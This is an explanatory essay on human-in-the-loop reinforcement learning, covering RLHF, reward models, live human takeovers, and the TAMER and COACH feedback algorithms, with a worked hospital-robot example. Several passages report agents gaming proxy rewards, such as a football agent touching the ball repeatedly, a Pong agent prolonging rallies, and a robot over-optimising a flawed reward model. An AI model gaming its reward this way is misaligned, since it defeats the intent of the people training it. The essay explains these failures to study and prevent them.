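# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: how human feedback and expert guidance shape an agent's conduct and people's trust in it

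## What human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which people's input changes what a robot or software agent learns during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. People can add to that score, change the criteria behind it, take over the controls or supply examples. Engineers use these methods when nobody can write down a complete formula for good behaviour, or when unaided trial and error would be slow or dangerous.

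### The learning problem

A robot delivers medicines along a hospital corridor where patients, visitors and staff are walking. At each moment the robot is in a *state*, s, which includes its position and speed, where the people are and which door it is heading for. It chooses an *action*, a, such as driving on, waiting or steering left. The surroundings then change to a new state, s′, and the robot receives a *reward*, r, a single number that scores what just happened. The robot's *policy*, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, so π(a|s) is the probability that the robot chooses action a in state s. Training is a search for the policy that gives the robot the most reward over time.

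A robot that maximised only its next reward would have no reason to wait for anyone, so the theory needs a measure of long-term reward. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total reward the robot can expect from s onwards if it follows its policy: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, averaged over the possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected total if the robot first takes action a, whether or not its policy would have chosen it, and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out all of these in general form.

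Suppose the engineers award 10 points for a delivery, take away 10 for bumping into someone (which also ends the trip), and give nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The door is three moves away and a visitor is crossing. Driving on carries a 30% risk of a collision. Without a collision, the delivery comes on the third move and is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 now, so Q for driving on is 0.7 × 8.1 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.67. Waiting for one move removes the risk but delays the delivery by a step, so Q for waiting is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Under a half-trained policy that chooses each action half the time, the state has a value of 4.98, so waiting has an advantage of +2.31 and driving on has an advantage of −2.31. Many training algorithms work by repeatedly making actions with a positive advantage more likely.

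This reward is the same whether a robot brushes past a patient's sleeve or leaves a metre of space, so training on it will not favour either behaviour.

### Off-policy learning and the replay buffer

At the start the robot has no reliable Q-function and must estimate one from experience. Each move yields a record of the form (s, a, r, s′). Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, uses each record to nudge the estimate:

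Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here η is the step size, and the part in parentheses is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, a′. The "max" matters for human guidance because the update uses the next action with the highest estimated value, even if a different action was taken. The record can therefore come from an earlier version of the policy, the logs of another system, or a nurse who steered the robot by joystick. Researchers call this *off-policy* learning. An on-policy algorithm such as SARSA uses the next action that the current policy picks, so it learns the value of that policy, including its exploratory actions.

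Off-policy algorithms can keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which they draw training examples. As Murphy explains, the buffer lets the algorithm reuse each record many times, and drawing records at random breaks up the similarity between consecutive moments, which makes training more stable. An on-policy method cannot use a buffer this way because most of the stored records come from policies the agent no longer follows. However, combining off-policy data, a neural network estimator, and updates based on the network's own estimates can make those estimates grow without bound. One common remedy is to compute the estimates used in the updates with an older, frozen copy of the network.

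### Where a person can act on training

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, identify four stages where human advice can enter: the reward, the value function, the policy, and the choice of the current action. Stored data is worth adding to this list because robots can learn from live human takeovers. Work on chatbots adds two earlier stages: the scoring criteria and the objective itself.

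| Point of entry | What a person might do in the corridor | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Press a button to praise or criticise the way the robot passed | The number the robot learns from |
| Policy | Signal that waiting was the right choice | The probability of waiting, directly |
| Action carried out | Stop the robot, or steer it | What happens next, and so which states the robot meets |
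| Data stored | Drive the route by hand and save the run | The examples in the replay buffer |
| Scoring criteria | Write down how many points a wide berth is worth | Every later reward |
| Choice of objective | Vote on whether calm corridors outrank fast deliveries | What the training is for |

Adding the human's number to the engineers' reward seems the simplest of these, but extra rewards can distort the task. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. A bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising each state is, avoids this problem. Over a whole trip these bonuses add up to a constant, so the best policy stays the same. Such a bonus can therefore speed up learning, but it cannot teach the robot to keep its distance if the original reward did not depend on distance.

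*Evaluative feedback* indicates how good an agent's behaviour was, but not what it should do instead. An algorithm that treats this feedback as ordinary reward will assign some of the credit to earlier actions. Some researchers whom Najar and Chetouani survey think this is a mistake, because a person who praises an action has already considered its consequences. They treat the feedback as a direct measure of the action's value and set the discount factor γ to zero.

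A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task. It requires more of the teacher, who must be able to perform the task. In an *intervention*, a person blocks the agent's action or takes control while the agent is running, and the action the person then takes is the *correction*. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot training, notes that interventions affect where the data come from, which actions the robot executes and how the resulting records influence learning. HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms, stores corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience.

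What the robot learns when the nurse takes the joystick also depends on the algorithm. One algorithm treats the nurse's steering as a model to imitate. Another, as *BEE* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work, treats the takeover as information about reward or value, for instance as a sign that the robot was heading for trouble. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as reference signals that shape the policy update directly, on the view that partial imitation weakens their effect.

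### How wide is the loop?

Some researchers use the term much more broadly. In their survey and position paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that all reinforcement learning has humans in the loop. They divide the work into four phases. During development, machine-learning specialists define the states, actions and reward. During learning, experts in the task give feedback, advice or demonstrations, and may forbid certain actions. During evaluation, such experts test the policy and decide whether it is ready, needs more training, or rests on a badly posed problem. During deployment, customers and end-users decide where and how the agent works, and developers decide whether it should keep learning. The phases form a cycle because an agent that does poorly in evaluation returns to an earlier phase.

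Taylor (2023), who also co-wrote the survey, had already made much the same case in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*. In response to the idea that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence, he argued that the reward function has to come from somewhere, and at present it comes from a person.

This is too wide as a definition, although it is hard to dispute as a reply to claims that agents learn all by themselves. If writing the reward function puts a person in the loop, then a programmer who sets an agent to play a video game and leaves it alone is also in the loop, and all reinforcement learning counts as human-in-the-loop. Anyone who wants to know whether human guidance makes a robot more considerate would have nothing to compare it with.

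Both works also contain a narrower idea of human-in-the-loop learning. The survey's abstract describes human input that enters while the agent is learning and allows repeated updates. Taylor separates the decisions people must make before any learning can happen, such as whether to build a simulator, from the help they may give with the learning itself. Human input counts in this narrower sense if the agent would have learned something different had people acted differently after training began. The nurse's use of the joystick therefore counts, but the engineer's earlier choice of collision penalty does not, though that choice may well matter more to patients than anything the nurse does.

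By this test, an agent that keeps learning in deployment can have its users in the loop. Rubrics are harder to classify. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, often written by experts, against which an answer is scored. If its authors finish it before training starts and never change it, it is part of the design, like the collision penalty. They are in the loop if they rewrite it after reading the agent's answers and training then resumes. Reward models raise a similar question, since they are trained to predict human judgments and are then used in place of the people who made those judgments.

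### Sociality and trust

People guide agents to make them more capable and to improve how they treat others. *Sociality* is how well an agent behaves with and among people, for example by keeping a comfortable distance, cooperating or responding with care. It has no standard unit, so a study has to choose something observable to measure. For a robot in a hospital corridor, that could be the smallest gap it leaves when passing someone, or how many times an hour people have to step aside. For a chatbot, readers could rate the care in its replies without knowing which version wrote them. Physical measurements are easy to repeat but can mislead, because a robot that stops whenever it sees a patient may keep its distance but block the corridor. Ratings are closer to what people care about, but they depend on whom the researchers ask.

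*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar definition that also includes willingness to share tasks and information with the system. An agent's sociality and a person's trust in it can change independently. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire or by observing behaviour, such as whether the nurse gives an urgent sample to the robot or carries it herself. *UniIntervene++* describes a robot-learning system, Sirius, that uses takeovers as evidence of how far the supervisor trusts the robot. This requires no extra data collection, but a supervisor who rarely takes over may have stopped watching.

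Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is. Relying on the system when it is wrong is over-trust, and refusing its advice when it is right is under-trust. To measure calibration, researchers need to know both whether the system was right and whether the person relied on it. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which merely labelling advice as AI-generated led participants to follow it against their own correct judgment. A rise in trust scores on a questionnaire could therefore reflect over-trust. Xiao and colleagues also rate learning from human feedback as a strong support for trust, but this is their assessment, not a measured effect.

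### Experts and representatives

Retzlaff and colleagues sort the people around an agent into machine-learning specialists, domain experts and end-users, largely by what they know. Their running example is a forestry robot, which has to handle rough ground and bystanders. A bystander fits none of the three categories. She may know nothing about forestry or robots and has not bought the product, but she is in the robot's path, so if her view should count, it must be for some reason other than her skill.

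In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes two kinds of judgment used to train language models: those that count as evidence because of what the person knows, and those that carry authority because of who the person is. The distinction also applies to robots. An *expert* is someone whose guidance counts because of skill or knowledge in the task, and a *representative* is someone whose guidance counts because he or she stands for the people affected. For example, a physiotherapist can say how much room a patient on crutches needs to turn round. A physiotherapist's expertise doesn't determine how many minutes of delay are acceptable for a calmer corridor, and the people who walk there have a claim to decide that.

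The difference affects how developers should choose people and check their work. On Coyne's account, developers should pick experts for their competence, and can reasonably test whether the experts agree with one another, since agreement suggests that they are tracking a real standard. Developers should choose representatives by random or representative sampling. Excluding those who disagree would take away the only reason to listen to the group. Coyne likens such a group to a "mini-legislature", whose verdicts give developers a reason to act even when they think the verdicts are wrong. No single annotator has that authority, and the group probably has it only if the developers consent.

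One objection is that the group isn't really independent, because developers choose the questions and the method of counting. Coyne answers that governments also create agencies and then let them operate independently. This shows that independence is possible, but not that any particular company has granted it.

A representative sample does not always carry authority either. Developers may treat it as a poll that gives evidence of what a community thinks, and set it aside if they find better evidence. Many paid annotators are neither experts nor representatives. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they selected annotators based on agreement with their own judgments. Coyne does not object to this for questions of style, but he worries about developers who advertise the judgment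 of experts or the public while keeping the decisions for themselves. Responsibility for any harm then appears to shift to people who never had control.

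## How it differs from training on a reward model

Annotators helped train InstructGPT by comparing its answers. OpenAI used their choices to train a *reward model*, which then scored new answers. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the best-known way of bringing human judgment into an AI system. The annotators did not steer InstructGPT while it was learning, as someone guiding an agent with a joystick would, but the two approaches differ by less than it first appears.

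### From comparisons to a policy

The first step is to collect *preference data*, records of which of two outputs a person judged better. Suppose engineers show 100 people two clips of the hospital robot meeting a visitor. In clip A the robot passes close to the visitor, and in clip B it leaves a wide gap. Eighty people prefer B.

The second step turns these choices into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each option a hidden score, r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring one option depends only on the gap between the scores:

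P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B)))

Chess ratings use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. The formula gives 80% when the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Only gaps matter, so the engineers can set A at 0 and B at 1.39. In practice, a neural network scores each clip, and training adjusts the network to give the recorded choices the highest possible probability. The network can then score clips that nobody has compared.

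In the third step the agent learns from these scores. The engineers want a policy that scores well without straying far from a *reference policy*, usually the agent as it was before this stage. They therefore maximise

average r − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. It is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new policy's own choices, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The weight β sets the price of moving. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

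π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an option and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference policy passes closely half the time and widely half the time, and β is 0.5, then A has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and B has a weight of exp(2.77) = 16. The trained robot therefore chooses B 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time. Always choosing B would raise the average score from 1.30 to 1.39, but it would also raise the penalty from 0.23 to 0.35, so the score minus the penalty would be slightly lower.

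The robot does not reproduce the raters' 80–20 split, as it would if β were 1. With a smaller β, it would almost never pass closely. The raters' answers do not determine β, so the engineers decide how strongly the robot favors the majority view.

### From video games to chatbots

Earlier researchers had used comparisons to learn rewards on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to simulated robots and Atari video games, and hid the true score from the agent. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised using rewards predicted by the current reward model. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice. The third process kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

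With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on Atari, where agents trained with 5,500 comparisons improved at most of the games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

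InstructGPT later applied the same three steps to language. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples to teach the model to follow instructions, 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 to optimise the policy. Recipes have since grown, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model, mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and added reward models for general preferences only in the last stage. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one. Preference training now mostly shapes style, such as whether a chatbot responds warmly or briskly to someone panicking about a presentation. Most implementations still use the KL penalty.

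Language models now also supply many of the comparisons. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have systematic biases that can carry over into the trained model. When a language model makes the comparisons, people influence the agent only through that model's training and instructions.

Some methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, runs the formula for the best policy backwards. If π is the best policy for some set of scores, then the gap between two scores must be

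r(B) − r(A) = β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)) − β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A))

Engineers can write the reward in terms of the policy, put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, and train the policy directly on the comparisons. This removes the separate stage of training a reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose.

### When the reward model is wrong

Suppose the robot has a third manoeuvre, C, which no rater has seen. It gives the visitor even more room by swinging across the doorways of the patients' rooms. The reward model has learned that more room is better, so it scores C at 2.0. That score isn't based on any rater's judgment of C; as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a reward model's scores away from the labelled data are extrapolations.

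If the reference policy chooses A, B and C equally often, and β is still 0.5, then C has a weight of exp(4) = 54.6, compared with 16 for B and 1 for A, so the robot chooses C 76% of the time. Now suppose 95 out of 100 people would have preferred B to C if asked. C's true score is then 1.39 − ln 19 = −1.56, and the training has made the robot worse.

A reference policy that chooses A, B and C equally often is a harsh test, because a robot would rarely start out doing something as odd as C a third of the time. The table also shows what happens if the robot starts out choosing C once in 100 passes and splits the rest equally between A and B.

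| Starting share of C | Training | A | B | C | Average score from the reward model | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | β = 0.5 | 1% | 22% | 76% | 1.84 | −0.88 |
| 1% | None yet | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1% | β = 0.5 | 6% | 88% | 6% | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| 1% | β = 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 1.94 | −1.27 |

Training helps when output C is rare and the penalty is firm. If the engineers weaken the penalty, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true score collapses, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. Checking the reward model beforehand may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the worst of three outputs has the highest score but initially appears only 2% of the time, so the scores still correlate with true quality across the system's usual outputs.

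Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used labels from a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and treated the large model's score as the true score. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. Training on more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The KL penalty only had the effect of stopping early, since policies at the same KL divergence had the same true score with or without it, though the researchers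 warned that this finding could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods.

How far a policy can safely drift depends on how much preference data there is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proved that in a simplified setting the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about ln M, further drift brings no more true reward. The gain grows slowly with M, much as the tallest person in a crowd is only slightly taller when the crowd is ten times larger. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model standing in for people, the results closely fitted the predicted dependence on M. For the smallest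 reward models a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but both curves show steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%.

### A supervisor in the corridor

A nurse beside the robot doesn't have to think of C in advance. The first time the robot swings towards the doorways, she takes the joystick, brings it back and steers it well clear of the visitor.

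| | Comparisons and a reward model | A supervisor at the controls |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal says | B is better than A | Stop this, and do that instead |
| When it arrives | After the behaviour, often in batches | During the behaviour |
| What stands between person and policy | A model that predicts raters' choices | The learning algorithm, often with a learned Q-function |
| Whose judgment it is | That of many raters, pooled | The nurse's own |
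| What an hour of human time buys | About 1,000 quick comparisons, at the pace Christiano and colleagues reported | One hour of one robot's practice |

When a nurse takes control from the agent at a doorway, she protects whoever is about to step through, which comparing the agent's behaviors afterwards cannot do. The takeover teaches the agent less than it might seem to, because the record covers one doorway on one afternoon and the algorithm has to work out which features of the scene mattered. If the algorithm stores what it learns in a Q-function, that estimate can be as wrong about unfamiliar situations as a reward model, but the nurse is still there to take over again when the agent goes wrong.

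She is also one identifiable person, so the hospital can ask her why she intervened. Pooled comparisons are harder to trace to individuals. Our 80–20 split could come from 80 people who always want the robot to keep its distance and 20 who always want it to hurry past, or from 100 people who each choose B four times out of five. Both give a gap of 1.39, although only the first group contains a minority with a settled view. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify such groups, and that researchers would need rankings of three or more options.

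*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws the political conclusion that pooling comparisons applies a hidden rule for combining people's views and does not recover a neutral "human preference". The rule depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the scores. In the corridor example, that rule and the engineers' choice of β gave the view of 20% of raters 6% of the passes. Some researchers try to make the rule explicit, for instance with simulated voters. The nurse does not solve this problem, because her view may belong to the minority and nobody chose her to speak for the patients.

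### The case for the reward model

Live supervision is expensive. Christiano and colleagues ruled out using human feedback directly as the reward because their agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. At the minimum wage they assumed, about $7 an hour, paying someone to watch 1,000 hours of play would cost about $7,000. Labelling 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost about $36, slightly more than the $25 they spent on computing. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the researchers estimated that the reward model cut the human effort about a thousandfold.

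Human labels have become more expensive. Lambert puts a single human comparison at $1 to more than $10 as of 2026, against less than a cent for one from an AI model, and describes a $500,000 data contract as a smaller one. Even so, developers pay for each label once and the reward model uses it in every later score, whereas a supervisor can guide an agent only while on shift.

Comparisons also work for behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as the one-legged robot's backflip. Christiano and colleagues also found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their numerical scores.

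Raters can also get to see C later. Once the robot chooses C 76% of the time, about a third of randomly paired clips will compare C with B. If 95 out of 100 raters prefer B and the engineers refit the reward model, C's score falls to −1.56 and its share of passes falls to about 0.3%. Fresh comparisons are a good way to catch over-optimisation, because it drives the agent towards the behaviour that raters most need to see.

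When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the human comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people should give feedback throughout training.

I find this reply convincing for chatbots and simulated robots, where developers can discard a bad output before it reaches anyone. But in a working corridor, raters see a clip of C only after a robot has crossed a patient's doorway. Live supervision is worth the effort when early mistakes do real harm and the agent needs little practice, as with HIL-SERL's robot arm.

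### A difference of degree

The raters who compared clips while the Atari agents practised were in the loop, because their answers could still change what the agents learned. Raters are outside the loop if a company buys one set of comparisons, fits a reward model to them and freezes it. Much commercial practice falls in between. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developers of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, collected comparisons in 14 stages.

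The signals also have a common mathematical form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, praise and even switching a robot off as choices. For each signal, the researcher lists the options the person had and works out what each one means as robot behaviour. Someone who presses the off button has chosen "what the robot did so far, then standing still" over "what the robot was about to do". The probability of choosing option c is

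P(c) = exp(k r(c)) / Σ exp(k r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options and k measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The nurse's takeover then becomes a comparison in which she chose B over C. The faulty reward model gave that choice a probability of only 35%, so the takeover is evidence against the model. If the algorithm treats her as infallible and lowers C's score until it no longer exceeds B's, the robot could still choose C 48% of the time, given an even reference and β at 0.5. A single comparison shows only that B is at least as good. To make the robot give up C, the algorithm has to infer more from the takeover, for instance that C would have led to disaster. Jeon and colleagues suggest this inference for a person who switches a robot off in a panic. Engineers still have to decide how much to infer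 from a takeover, because the shared formula does not specify it.

### Do people choose this way?

The formula makes strong assumptions about people. Jeon and colleagues derive it from the idea that a person usually settles for a good enough option, adding as few other assumptions as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* defends it as a deliberately minimal approximation that is useful because it gives a simple training objective. Small changes to the formula affect the result. If raters answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the gap between A and B in the corridor would rise from ln 4 to ln 5, and B's share of passes from 94% to 96%.

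It is also unclear what people judge when they watch a clip. The standard method assumes that they add up the rewards within it. Suppose the robot moves twice towards the door in one clip and twice away from it in another. It doesn't complete the delivery in either clip, so both have the same total reward, but most people would prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge *regret*, or how far each action fell short of the best one available. Regret fitted a set of real human preferences better than total reward did.

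*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that if people judge an action by its advantage, meaning how it compares with what else the agent could have done, a standard reward model learns that advantage and treats it as a reward. COACH, an algorithm that learns from live praise and criticism, interprets feedback as advantage from the start. The issue may matter less for chatbots, because the usual training method follows whether people judge by reward or by advantage, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). That paper explores influencing people to make choices that fit the algorithm's assumption, instead of changing the algorithm to fit people. This could produce cleaner data, but on questions of values it risks influencing the views that developers wanted to learn.

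Pooling can also produce preferences that no scores can represent. Suppose one rater ranks the robot's options as close pass, wide pass, wait. A second ranks them wide, wait, close, and a third ranks them wait, close, wide. Each rater is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer close to wide, two-thirds prefer wide to waiting, and two-thirds prefer waiting to close. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score, as if the raters were indifferent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), which presents a cycle of this kind, describes an alternative in which engineers train a model of the preferences themselves, then look for a policy that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. In this example, that policy chooses each option a third of the time.

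*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that preference labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that a rater may reward a long or confident answer even when it is wrong. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object more broadly to modelling people as unbiased choosers who make random mistakes. They want models that vary with the person and the context and that change over time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) explains that if this standard model cannot predict what people do when researchers know the reward, researchers cannot use it to infer the right reward from behaviour.

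These objections apply to live supervision too. In a summary of *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner (2023) notes that a person's energy and motivation can change during an interaction. A nurse may intervene less towards the end of a night shift because she is tired, and an algorithm that counts every pass she allows as approval will also learn from those she was too tired to stop.

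## Live praise and criticism from a trainer

A nurse can praise or criticise a robot just by watching it and pressing a button, whereas correcting it with a joystick requires her to know how to drive it. The simplest way to use her button presses is to treat them as reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This works if people use the button in the way the algorithm is designed for.

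### What people do with a reward button

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested this assumption on 18 people. Each taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie ran ordinary Q-learning. At any moment, a participant could drag the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to attach the reward to it. The instructions called these rewards feedback messages and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

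Many participants tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. Fifteen of them rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Najar and Chetouani call this *guidance* because it concerns future actions, and use *feedback* for signals about past ones. Q-learning treats every reward as feedback on the action Sophie has just taken, so a hint about the bowl reinforces whatever action came before it.

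People also gave more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most participants showed this bias even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on criticism because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines whether a robot's appearance affects the bias.

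The participants changed their habits as they worked out how Sophie learned. Most stopped attaching rewards to objects, a habit that had made no difference to the algorithm. They also gave more rewards per action as training went on, and said in interviews that they had realised the rewards were helping. All but one taught Sophie the task, so Q-learning can still work when people give rewards in these ways, at least in a small game. Later versions of the simulated robot accepted guidance, and a separate button for encouragement led people to use the reward signal more purely for evaluation.

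### TAMER: predicting the trainer

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built an agent that seeks only immediate praise, since the trainer has already thought ahead. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), ignores the task reward and fits a function H(s, a), which predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. At each time step the agent goes through the same loop:

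1. It collects the trainer's signal, h, since the last step. If there is none, it skips the update, because the trainer may be distracted or satisfied.
2. It divides the credit for h among its recent actions.
3. It compares h with the signal that H predicted for that mix of actions, and adjusts H to shrink the error.
4. It takes the action with the highest H in the current state.

The second step accounts for the trainer's reaction time. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, the car acts about every 0.15 seconds, faster than any trainer can respond. Knox and Stone assumed that a press follows the action it refers to by 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press arrives just as a time step ends, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

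An agent that always takes the highest-rated action can still discover better ones through criticism. Criticism lowers an action's H until another action has the highest H, and the agent then tries that one.

Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the nearest comparable algorithm needed some 120 games to reach 50. The best methods for Tetris eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. Most of the trainers stopped by the fifth game, saying they could not make the agent any better. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people outperformed a standard algorithm tuned for longer-run performance in the first five attempts, after which the two performed about equally. The four Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background did at least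 as well as the rest. Human feedback sped up early learning in both tasks, but the Tetris agents soon stopped improving.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, later used neural networks to apply the method to agents with far more complex inputs.

### COACH: judging against current behaviour

TAMER works best if the same action in the same state always deserves the same signal. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones, and the trainers scored each step from −50 to 50.

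The researchers had in fact scripted the dog's behavior. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary. On average, people praised the first step of that route if their dog had previously been bad (+9.8) and criticized it if the dog had been passable (−18.3) or good (−10.8).

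MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the advantage, which compares an action with the policy's usual behaviour. A passable step has a positive advantage for a dog that usually does badly and a negative one for a dog that usually does well. For a dog that has always been passable, the step has an advantage of zero, so its scores should have fallen between the other two, but they were the lowest of all. They did not differ significantly from the scores for the dog that usually does well. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but only weak evidence that people judge by advantage.

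Their algorithm is COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, with the help of a second component, the critic, which estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place. After action a in state s receives feedback f, the policy's parameters θ change by

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move θ to make the chosen action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the opposite way.

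Suppose the hospital robot meets a visitor and can either wait or drive on. A single number θ sets its preference, with π(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), and α is 1. The gradient is 1 − π(wait) if the robot waited and −π(wait) if it drove on. At the start θ is 0 and the odds are even. The robot waits and the nurse presses +1, so

θ = 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

and the probability of waiting rises to 62%. If the robot had driven on and she had pressed −1, the change would have been 1 × (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5, with the same result. A second +1 for waiting adds 0.38 to θ and takes the probability to 71%.

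The real-time version of COACH allows for the trainer's reaction time by applying each signal to the action taken a fixed time earlier, 0.2 seconds in the researchers' tests. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent gradients, so that one signal can strengthen a whole sequence of actions.

One of the researchers used a games controller to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, in five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. For one behaviour, the trainer used a technique from animal training. He or she taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, then gave a strong reward for the whole approach. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. The test had a single expert trainer and no scores, so it was a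 demonstration rather than a measured comparison.

### When the praise stops

Trainers usually stop praising a habit eventually. Suppose a nurse teaches a robot to wait for visitors and then stops giving feedback. The robot keeps waiting under both TAMER, which skips its update when there is no feedback, and COACH, which multiplies the gradient by zero. Under an algorithm that treats silence as a reward of zero, the robot would gradually lose the habit.

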